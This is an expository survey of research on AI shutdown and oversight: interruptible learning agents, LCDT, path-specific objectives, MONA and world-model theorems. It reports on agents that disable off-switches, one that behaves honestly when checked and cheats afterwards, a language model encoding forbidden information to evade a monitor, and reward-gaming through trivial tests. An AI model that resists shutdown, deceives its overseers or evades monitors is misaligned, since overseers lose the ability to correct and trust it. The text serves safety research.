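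Holtman's planner has no reason to place the lottery bet, because its planning world gives full probability to the futures in which the ticket loses and the agent presses the button. In those futures, the agent carries on without the prize. Assuming that a press will do nothing is therefore safer than scoring only the futures without a press, although both make the planner neglect its stop button.

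### Learning agents that get interrupted

Many reinforcement-learning agents don't plan with a world model that designers could change. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether people could repeatedly interrupt such an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. The average reward for carrying a box falls to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owners wanted it to keep carrying boxes and put up with being switched off in the rain.

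Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience can also distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still, as if it had chosen to. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

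Whether this works depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the total future reward for each action in each state. After each step, they update the estimate using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in that next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually performs there. When a person stops the robot outside, Q-learning still values being outside at 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa's value drops to 0.5 because it averages in the times when the robot had to stand still.

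Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their modified version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption.

In another of their examples, an agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 a step or move to a place where it earns 1 a step but may be interrupted. The agent values each reward half as much for every step it has to wait. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying 1.8. If every visit carries at least a 50% chance of interruption, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays where nobody can interrupt it. A safely interruptible agent moves anyway and earns less than it could.

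The proofs require the button to fail some of the time, with a failure rate that shrinks towards zero, because an agent that people could always stop might never explore enough to learn its task. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, and they present it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. For that agent, a press at step t works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

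As Arbital points out, these agents can't change their own code or reason about themselves. The result shows that learning need not teach an agent to avoid the button, but it doesn't cover an agent that could rewrite its own learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong also left open what to do about planned interruptions. If operators shut a robot down every night at two, it should put down what it is carrying just before then, but an agent that has learned to ignore interruptions won't.

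Two 2017 papers built on this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extended the idea to several agents that learn side by side. *Enter the Matrix* proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps collecting reward and so never learns that a press loses it reward. This avoids the need for a button that improves slowly, but the simulation must be good enough that the agent can't tell it from the real world.

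### Which algorithms ignore the override

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, one of which has an off-switch. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and one square on the way has a 50% chance of stopping it for good. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, so an agent that maximizes reward will press it first.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared four learning algorithms on this test and two others. The algorithms were Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Virtual Sarsa learns from the actions its own policy would have chosen, much like Safe Sarsa, while Empirical Sarsa learns from what actually happened. The evolution strategies method tries many variants of a whole policy and moves towards those that get the most reward.

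In the most revealing test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing it properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

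| Algorithm | With the supervisor | Disables its off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits everywhere, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in the simulation, exploits in reality | Yes | No |

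For each algorithm, all 100 training runs gave the same result in the supervisor test. The rules of the game give average scores per attempt of about −2.6 for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, 0.6 for Empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for evolution strategies. An agent that did the task honestly would score 1.8. Evolution strategies did best because it learned to look honest during the check and cheat afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still the better agents to have, because they cheat openly and the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

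They also prove why the algorithms differ. If Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa try every action in every state often enough, they settle on the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed their actions. This holds for every kind of override, including one that depends on the agent's whole policy, as the supervisor's does. Evolution strategies use only the total reward, so they adapt to the override like any other feature of the world. Empirical Sarsa ignores an override of its current action but takes future ones into account, so it avoids the supervisor without learning to deceive it.

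The last column of the table shows the drawback of ignoring overrides. In this test the agent passes a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The algorithms that leave the off-switch alone drink the whisky, because they plan as if the random actions won't happen, just as they do with overrides. The algorithms that avoid the whisky disable the switch. A robot that plans without accounting for its overseers' interventions would also fail to account for damage to its own motors.

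Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases if they decide in advance which changes to the agent's actions count as overrides. If the agent's records show the action it chose at each step, even when a random one replaced it, Q-learning treats the stumble as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the change depends solely on the state and the action the agent chose, and if the designers classify the changes correctly. In the off-switch test, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training. A proof about the policy that learning eventually reaches therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour during training.

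These results cover small grids and simple algorithms. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make actions followed by high reward more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these among the methods that are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change can sometimes fix them. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether every method of this kind could be fixed. If people regularly cut short such a model's tasks during training, and the lost reward counts against its earlier actions, the model can learn to avoid being stopped.

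## Planning as if people would not react

Holtman's interlock planner predicts that the stop button does nothing, but it still predicts how people respond to threats, favours and lies. The factory machine could therefore gain by blocking the button and then threatening its operators. Two other designs keep the operators in the model but leave out the planner's influence on their decisions, so the planner predicts no gain from threatening or deceiving them.

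### Cutting the links to other people's decisions

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, modifies causal decision theory, which uses a diagram of what causes what to pick the action with the best expected consequences. The L stands for "lonely" because the planner chooses as if it couldn't influence anyone.

In the diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Some of the things they connect are decisions, made by the planner or by other agents, and the diagram has to label them as decisions. The planner then works as follows:

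1. It follows every path of arrows from its current decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.
2. It deletes the last arrow on each of those paths.
3. It gives each decision it has cut off a fixed probability distribution, based on a prior estimate of what the planner itself would do.
4. It picks the action with the best expected result in the altered diagram.

Suppose the prior gives the factory machine a 2% chance of threatening its operators, and the operators give in to one threat in ten. In the altered diagram, the operators have a 0.2% chance of handing over materials whether or not the machine threatens them. Blocking the stop button first would take an extra step without raising that chance, so the machine has no reason to do it. Threatening the operators wouldn't raise the chance either, but it has no downside for the machine.

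The cuts apply only when the planner chooses actions. While learning, it can use an accurate model in which its actions do affect people. One reader of the post expected a planner with such a model to notice the missing arrows and restore them. Hubinger answered that restoring them would mean changing its own later decisions, which also appears pointless in the altered diagram.

### Behaving well until nobody is watching

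To show why this removes the motive for deception, Shimi and Hubinger describe a planner that chooses to cooperate or defect at each of a series of steps. An overseer inspects only the early steps, and the planner can't tell whether the current step is inspected. Defecting at an inspected step earns 1, and the overseer then stops the planner. Defecting at an uninspected step earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next step.

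With one inspected step followed by nine uninspected ones, a planner that always defects earns 1. If it defects a quarter of the time at each step, it passes the inspection three times in four and then almost always defects later, for an average of about 3. This is the best it can do, so a planner that considers the whole series will usually cooperate in case someone is watching. (With one step of each kind, the best rate of defection is five in eight. The post gives one in three, which is the answer to the older puzzle it adapts, with different payoffs.)

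An LCDT planner removes the causal link between its action and the overseer's decision from its world model. Cooperating and defecting then look equally good at an inspected step, while at an uninspected step defecting is worth 4 and cooperating is worth less. Defecting has the higher expected score, so the planner always defects, including on the first step, where the overseer catches it.

Shimi and Hubinger want this result. Hubinger explained in the comments that the aim is a planner that misbehaves in use only if it also misbehaves in training, where people can correct it, rather than a planner with good goals. They don't say how to correct it, and one reader doubted that anyone could get good behaviour from a planner that ignores its effects on people.

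### What the planner can no longer do

An LCDT planner can't ask someone to open a door, because in its model the request doesn't change what the person does. It also can't work for a person's approval, since the rating is a human decision and the planner's model gives every answer the same rating. In a comment on the post, Holtman noted that the design fits better when a sensor provides the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders. The planner could then do its job without an incentive to manipulate them.

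Long projects are also a problem, because the planner treats its own later decisions as fixed. If its prior is that it will do nothing after this step, it will never start anything that takes two steps. If its prior is that it will carry on much as it is now, it can start building a paperclip factory and expect to finish. One reader pointed out that careful reasoning is a long series of steps, so the first prior would stop the planner from thinking things through, while the second would bring back long-term planning. Shimi accepted that this is a problem for a planner that tackles tasks directly.

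He and Hubinger would instead have the planner imitate something, with HCH as their main candidate. HCH is an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions with help from simulated copies of the same person, who can consult copies of their own. The planner scores well if its answer matches the one HCH would give, which it can do without influencing anyone.

However, an efficient simulation of a person may have to contain parts that count as agents. The planner would then ignore some of the effects of adjusting its own simulation and could adjust it badly. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the planner could simulate people without running agents inside itself but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

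### Counting only some effects

LCDT removes the planner's influence on every decision by every agent. Path-specific objectives let designers choose which influence to remove. This is the method of Farquhar and colleagues that earlier kept the factory's switch working in the planner's forecast. It divides the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part, which is easy to harm on purpose and hard to write a reward for.

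A reward can be hard to write because people have no agreed ranking of the possible outcomes, as with political opinions, or because the law forbids steering something, such as a share price. It can also be hard when the thing to protect is the mechanism that gives out rewards, because a planner that tampers with it also escapes the penalty for tampering.

Let *a* be an action that the planner is considering, *ā* a default action, *U* the total reward, and *Z*(*a*) the way the delicate state develops after *a*. An ordinary planner picks the action with the highest expected value of

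*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)).

A planner with a path-specific objective instead picks the action with the highest expected value of

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)).

The planner scores each action *a* as if the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action, while everything else responds to *a* as usual.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example where this matters. A system can influence a user called Bob towards a conspiracy theory. Bob rates the first attempt at −100, but it changes his mind, and he rates each further attempt at +100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, a system that maximizes the ratings Bob actually gives will influence him, because three attempts earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. With Bob's state of mind as the delicate state and leaving him alone as the default, the same three attempts score −100 each, or −300 in total, so the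 system leaves him alone.

If Bob's friends have already converted him, the system treats his conversion as the default and earns 100 each time it encourages him. Similarly, the ice-cream agent took the short path after the person had fallen into the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version of that agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path, earning an average reward of 1.43. With an 11-point penalty for each push, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for an ordinary agent.

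An overseer's judgement is harder to handle than Bob's opinions. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* explains that a system trained on human feedback has an incentive to manipulate people's preferences, because the preferences lie on the causal path from its behaviour to the feedback. Giving the people an AI assistant doesn't help, since the system then has an incentive to deceive the assistant as well. But if the designers hold the overseer's whole verdict fixed, the planner is as indifferent to approval as it is under LCDT. One solution is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and use it to score the planner, whose behaviour can then affect the verdict but not the standards behind it. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method.

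### Testing it on recommendations

Somebody has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, writing a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming that it stays the same. The estimate must not depend on the planner's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

They tried all three in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Twenty recommender systems competed for clicks. Every 10 steps, copies of the best systems replaced the worst. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return, so the competition favoured systems that made their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues marked tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being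 good but shouldn't try to change what people like.

Over 100 runs of each version, all three estimates reduced the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training. The systems predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Simulating a default policy, in this case random recommendations, worked slightly better than the other two estimates.

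This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the simulation, so they knew exactly how articles changed tastes. With real people, no experiment can measure the quantity the planner is supposed to maximize, except for effects one step ahead. That quantity combines the world after one action with the opinions people would have had after another, and nobody can observe both. Farquhar and colleagues say approximations may work under extra assumptions.

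### Who counts as an agent

LCDT only works if the diagram marks which of its variables are agents' decisions. Shimi and Hubinger say that it otherwise loses all its guarantees. If the model represents a person as a mass of neurons, none of them marked as an agent, the planner can look for inputs that make the neurons behave in ways that serve its goal. One reader imagined a planner concluding that it could never influence an agent but had found some useful inputs to a "biological neural net".

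Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a learned model would identify agents without help, because a system that predicts human writing has to learn what an agent is. They also suggested teaching the planner to copy the way people attribute intentions, since people tend to see agents where there are none, which is the safer mistake here. They gave no test for either idea. Holtman added that many models use a single variable for a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Designers would have to separate out the people, though he thought even an imperfect separation would prevent some manipulation.

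*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a more exact approach, which tests for agents by experiment. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand one 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left most of the time and let the mouse learn this, it starts going left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

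Their algorithms use the results of such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and what each decision is for. This is practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. It is much harder with factory operators, because someone would have to change what the operators' actions do and let them find out about the change.

The definition also excludes some things that designers would want to protect. A trained network generally isn't an agent under this definition once its developers stop training it, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the network and its training process together. A designer who tested only the finished network would not mark an automated overseer as an agent, so an LCDT planner could plan to influence it.

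Path-specific objectives don't require a definition of an agent, but designers have to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They also list practical difficulties, such as drawing a causal diagram of a world that isn't already divided into variables and observing things like beliefs.

### Reaching people another way

Even if the diagram labels every person correctly, the planner can still change what people's decisions lead to. A reader of the LCDT post imagined someone choosing between two buttons. In its model, the planner can't affect the choice, but it can predict the choice and swap the wires to change what the chosen button does.

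The factory's off-switch has the same weakness. An LCDT planner treats the operators' 0.3 chance of pressing it as fixed, but disabling the switch changes what a press does. If the switch cuts power to the machine's motors, disabling it still scores 9 against 7.9 for working, so the planner disables it. If the switch stops the planning program instead, disabling it affects only the planner's later decisions. The planner assumes its current action can't influence those decisions, so disabling the switch only wastes a step.

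Shimi replied that a planner which swaps the wires would do so openly, since it predicts no gain from hiding anything from people it can't influence. Overseers would therefore catch it in training. The reader agreed that it wouldn't try to hide. But if the overseers train away every trick they notice, only the ones they miss will remain.

The planner's actions can also change what options a person has. Suppose someone is flying a kite that the planner can burn. In the altered diagram, the person is still as likely as before to steer the kite left or right, so the planner's model can assign a 99% probability to the kite being gone and an 80% probability to the person flying it. Holtman observed that the calculation would still produce a score for a future in which the person mimes flying a kite, but that the score might be worthless.

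Hubinger accepted the contradiction because it appears only while the planner is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns. The reader replied that the planner would accept any amount of harm to people in return for a tiny gain elsewhere, since the people in its model carry on as if nothing had happened. Hubinger again answered that overseers would see this in training, and that a planner that only imitates HCH wouldn't do it. That answer covers the use he had in mind, but not a machine that works among people.

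A planner can also affect people without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting articles also happen to be radicalizing. A recommender that ignores its effect on the user's opinions will still recommend those articles and change the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues leave such side effects to future work.

### A related method in language models

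Nobody seems to have published an implementation of LCDT or path-specific objectives in a language model in 2025 or 2026. The closest published work is probably *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind. It removes a system's incentive to influence its own later steps, as LCDT does, but not its incentive to influence the people who judge it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later step. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) counts only the reward for the current step. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a score for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this score on the step's later results, so the system can learn long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

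In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote its own test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases, which let bad code pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In another test, the model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it didn't do this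 in any of five runs, and it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's score with the result a frozen model got when it finished the task. The system learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model's decision. The test for agents would miss this kind of automated judge.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to persuade its overseer that a bad step is a good one. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the answers the test cases expect. And the system would probably never learn a move like the one that baffled experts in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA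 for today's systems, because the risks from those systems are still limited. They suggest closer monitoring instead.

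## Whether a useful model must include the machine and its operators

LCDT, path-specific objectives and Holtman's interlocks all keep people and hardware in the planner's model and remove only some of their effects. The simplest proposal leaves both out entirely. One objection is that a coffee robot that can't predict its own arm's position will knock over the cup, and one that can't predict people will run into them. If every good planner has to model its machine and its operators, a planner whose model seems to omit them either does its job badly or has learned about them in a part of the system its designers didn't check.

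*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) repeats the usual engineering answer that a world model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. The argument is therefore about whether the off-switch is one of those properties, and some theorems seem to prove that it must be.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, define a regulator as whatever keeps outcomes steady against disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light are disturbances, and the regulator is a set of variables in the hunter's brain. Everything else about the bird and the gun is "the rest of the system".

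Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose a machine trims steel rods, and when a 103 mm rod arrives it sometimes cuts off 3 mm and sometimes 2 mm, leaving 100 or 101 mm. The output would vary less if the machine always cut these rods to whichever length was already more common, so the best trimmer never mixes cuts that give different results for the same length of rod. Alternating between cuts that give the same result is needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one fixed response to each state of the rest of the system, as Conant and Ashby proved. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states passed through a mapping.

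The good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of its paper suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a maths paper. A regulator that copies the system's state to its output counts as a model under the theorem's definition, and the proof assumes that the regulator can see the state perfectly. The measure of success also ignores whether the outcome is good, so a trimmer that cut every rod to the same useless length would score as well as one that cut every rod to the target length. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

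For the off-switch, it matters more where the boundary lies between the regulator and the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby's theorem requires the regulator to mirror the rest of the system. The hunter's brain isn't part of that rest, so the proof doesn't require a regulator to represent its own workings. But the regulator can be just one part of a body. In Conant and Ashby's cow example, the nervous system senses cold air at the skin and makes the muscles and liver produce heat before the blood cools. The cow's blood, muscles and liver are on the regulated side. A planner's battery, arm and power cable can also be on that side if the outcome depends on them.

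Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator and assumes much less. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. Each situation is a state of the agent paired with a state of its environment. An observer can then treat the agent's internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. They proved that these beliefs change with each sensor reading as a careful reasoner's would, although the agent may forget things.

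Under Virgo and colleagues' theorem, even a doorstop counts as having a model. It has only one state, so an observer credits it with a single belief that never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one at a time also counts, but with beliefs that change as the suspects are eliminated. Virgo and colleagues use the doorstop to explain why their theorem doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice to build a model before building a regulator. They also note that the model is always of the environment, even when the agent's job is to regulate itself, as when an animal keeps its own temperature steady.

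The theorem also applies to imagined environments. If an agent would succeed in an imagined environment, an observer can describe the agent as having a model of it. Holtman's interlock planner would do its job well in an environment where the stop button does nothing, so the planner is compatible with the theorem.

Wentworth's own repair comes closer to the objection. Suppose the factory machine inspects its surroundings in the morning, can store only a little of what it sees, and learns in the afternoon which of many orders it must fill. It has to store anything that could change the best way to fill any of those orders. Wentworth proved that if the orders are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best decisions is equivalent to a full probability estimate over the system's states. The orders are varied enough if, whenever two morning observations should lead to different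 estimates, the best plan for at least one order also differs.

Suppose the machine notices in the morning that someone has already disconnected its off-switch. With the full model, the machine has to remember this, because the best plan no longer includes a step to disable the switch. With the switch left out of the model, the best plan for every order is the same whether or not the switch is connected, so the smallest memory omits this fact. Whether the machine needs to know about its switch therefore depends on how its designers score plans.

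### What general agents have to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that strengthens the objection. Their agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. They assume that on every goal up to some depth n (the number of sub-goals in a sequence), the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed share of the best possible chance. They prove that an outsider can then reconstruct the probabilities that govern the environment just by watching what the agent chooses.

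The outsider does this by offering choices. To learn how often a lever produces a good part, the outsider could ask the agent to pull it 100 times and get either at most 40 good parts or more than 40. The agent's first move shows which alternative it is attempting. By changing the number 40 and noting where the agent switches, the outsider can work out how often the lever succeeds. If P is the true probability and δ is the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent falls short by, the error in the reconstruction is at most

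√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error in the estimate of an event's probability is at most 0.075 for an event that happens half the time. For an event that happens once in a thousand steps, as an emergency stop may well do, the error is at most 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The theorem is therefore consistent with the agent acting as if the event never happened. To guarantee an estimate within 50% of the true value, the agent would have to do as well on goals of nearly 9,000 sub-goals.

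Richens and colleagues also prove that agents optimizing only for the next moment don't need a world model. An outsider can't learn anything about the environment's probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. This is encouraging for designs that make a planner short-sighted, but the agents in the proof can't carry out any task that takes two steps.

The theorem assumes that every state of the environment is reachable from every other state. An off-switch that stops a machine permanently breaks this assumption, because nothing the machine does leads out of the "off" state. If the operators restart the machine every morning, the assumption can hold, and the theorem appears to rule out a competent planner whose world model leaves out the switch.

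But the theorem compares an agent's success with the best possible success, and the best possible plan may include disabling the switch. Suppose the goal is to finish ten shifts in a row without an interruption, and the operators stop the machine in 30% of shifts. A planner that ignores the switch and leaves it alone succeeds with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. A planner that disables the switch first almost always succeeds. The first planner falls too far short of the best result to count as a general agent at this depth. Designers who want a working off-switch have already accepted that loss, since the switch is there to let people stop the machine even when stopping makes it fail at its task.

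The theorem does show that an agent that comes close to the best possible result on every long goal, including goals that a shutdown would ruin, must have information about shutdowns encoded in its behaviour. Rewarding a planner for finishing long jobs no matter what therefore works against keeping shutdowns out of its world model.

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. So the theorem doesn't exclude a system that has the knowledge but doesn't use it in a particular search. The theorem also treats the agent as outside its environment, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei. It covers the planner's computer only if the designers include that computer in the environment's states and set goals that depend on it.

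The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to goals that combine no more than two different sub-goals. So the original requirement of full observation is a weak reason for leaving the switch out of the model. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. A planner that has to work in many factories with different wiring probably needs to learn more about switches than one that stays in a single hall.

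### Models that keep only what changes the score

Some model-based systems already leave out most of the world in order to perform better. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm and colleagues (2020) argue that a system with limited capacity should use it on what matters for planning. They treat two models as equivalent if both give the same Bellman updates for chosen sets of policies and value estimates. A Bellman update, a standard step in reinforcement learning, estimates a state's value as the reward from the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows.

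In the factory, a machine still running after step 3 can earn 7 more units, and one that is off can earn none. If the chance of shutdown at that point is 0.3, the correct update is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. A model without the shutdown gives 7, so it isn't value-equivalent. A value-equivalent model can't leave out a switch that people really use, because its use changes the score.

But the model can leave out the cause of the stoppage. Suppose it contains no switch or operators and predicts only that production ends after step 3 in 30% of cases. It also gives 4.9, so it is as good as the full model for a policy of steady work. It fails only when the policies being evaluated include disabling the switch. The correct value is then 7, but the simpler model still gives 4.9.

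Designers could therefore leave every policy that touches the switch out of the chosen set. The model would then learn how often the machine stops, but not that opening a panel makes any difference. However, training would not constrain the model's predictions for the excluded plans. If the planner's search includes those plans, it will rely on arbitrary forecasts, and one of them may greatly overestimate the benefit of opening the panel. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimization tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. The designers would have to exclude those plans from the search as well as from the training.

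If nobody presses the switch during training, the update is 7 with or without the switch in the model. The value-equivalence test then gives no reason to include the switch, and limited capacity is a reason to leave it out. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models learned this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity because they skip irrelevant detail. So a useful planner can lack a concept of its off-switch even if nobody tried to remove it, as long as the switch never mattered during training.

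When a planner learns its world model, the designers don't choose what the model leaves out. DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to plan in games, learns a model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and promising moves, but doesn't have to reconstruct what it observes. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts reward can fail to distinguish two situations that differ in something needed to choose the safe action. A factory planner built on this principle would leave out the off-switch if the switch had never affected output, and a cleaner who works behind the machine if nobody had ever reduced the planner's reward for injuring him.

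### Robots that model their own bodies

A planner's own hardware is hardest to leave out of its world model when the planner controls a robot. In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out how its own parts were arranged. It made a movement, recorded its sensor readings, and kept several candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a next movement for which the candidates predicted different readings. After repeating this, it used its best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait. Lipson's group has since built robots that learn the shape of their bodies from camera images and use what they learn to detect and adjust to damage.

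These robots clearly benefit from modelling themselves, but their self-models describe limbs and joints. A planner can represent the length of the robot's leg without having any variable for the computer it runs on or the people who can unplug it. The engineering evidence is mostly about modelling the body rather than the computer.

Modelling the machine and modelling its operators aren't entirely separate, however. Suppose operators slow down a walking robot by cutting power to one of its legs. A robot built to recover from damage would treat this as a broken leg and find a way to limp on. It would defeat a partial shutdown without modelling the people trying to stop it. To prevent this, designers have to tell the robot which changes to its actions come from its overseers, as in Langlois and Everitt's whisky test, and that puts some information about the overseers back into the model.

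There is also a practical reason to keep emergency stops in the training data. If engineers delete them, the model learns that a robot arm always finishes its swing, and the planner has no reason to keep a heavy load low or stay further from people. Stops are rare, and the error bound from Richens and colleagues shows that a planner can do well on its ordinary goals with a very poor estimate of a rare event. Engineers may therefore need to add stops in simulation or in drills for the model to predict them accurately.

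A planner's model can include stops again without restoring the motive to prevent them. In the earlier example, Holtman's planner scraps the emergency brake for half a unit of metal, although a shutdown without the brake scores −100 instead of 2. With a path-specific objective, the planner predicts a 0.3 chance of a stop whatever it does to the switch, but it also predicts what would happen during the stop. Keeping the brake scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and scrapping it scores 0.7 × 10.5 + 0.3 × (−100) = −22.65. The planner therefore keeps the brake and still gains nothing by disabling the switch. For machines that handle dangerous loads, this is a strong reason to prefer a model that includes the stop.

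### Tasks that are about computers

How much a planner must know about its own kind of hardware depends heavily on the job. Needing that knowledge and having a reason to keep the hardware running don't always go together.

| Task | What the model needs | Does the score depend on particular computers staying on? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a bridge | Steel, soil, loads | No |
| Predicting how a protein folds | Amino acids and the shapes they form | No |
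| Fetching coffee | The robot's body and battery, people in the corridor | Yes, the robot's own |
| Designing a chip | Circuits like those the planner runs on | No, if the score comes from a simulated chip |
| Scheduling a data centre | Servers, jobs, failures, maintenance | Yes, if the planner runs the live system |
| Training a new AI model | Chips, training code, tests, the people who approve runs | Yes, until the run finishes |
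| Testing a network's security | Processes, permissions, monitoring, ways to stop a program | Often, including the machine used for the test |

A model for bridge design loses nothing by leaving out the planner's computer. Even there, a planner that decides how long to keep searching needs to know roughly how fast it runs, but a single number for speed contains no information about an off-switch.

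Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, shows how far a system can go in working on its own hardware. The language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to servers that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres. It also simplified a circuit for an upcoming version of Google's AI chip and sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

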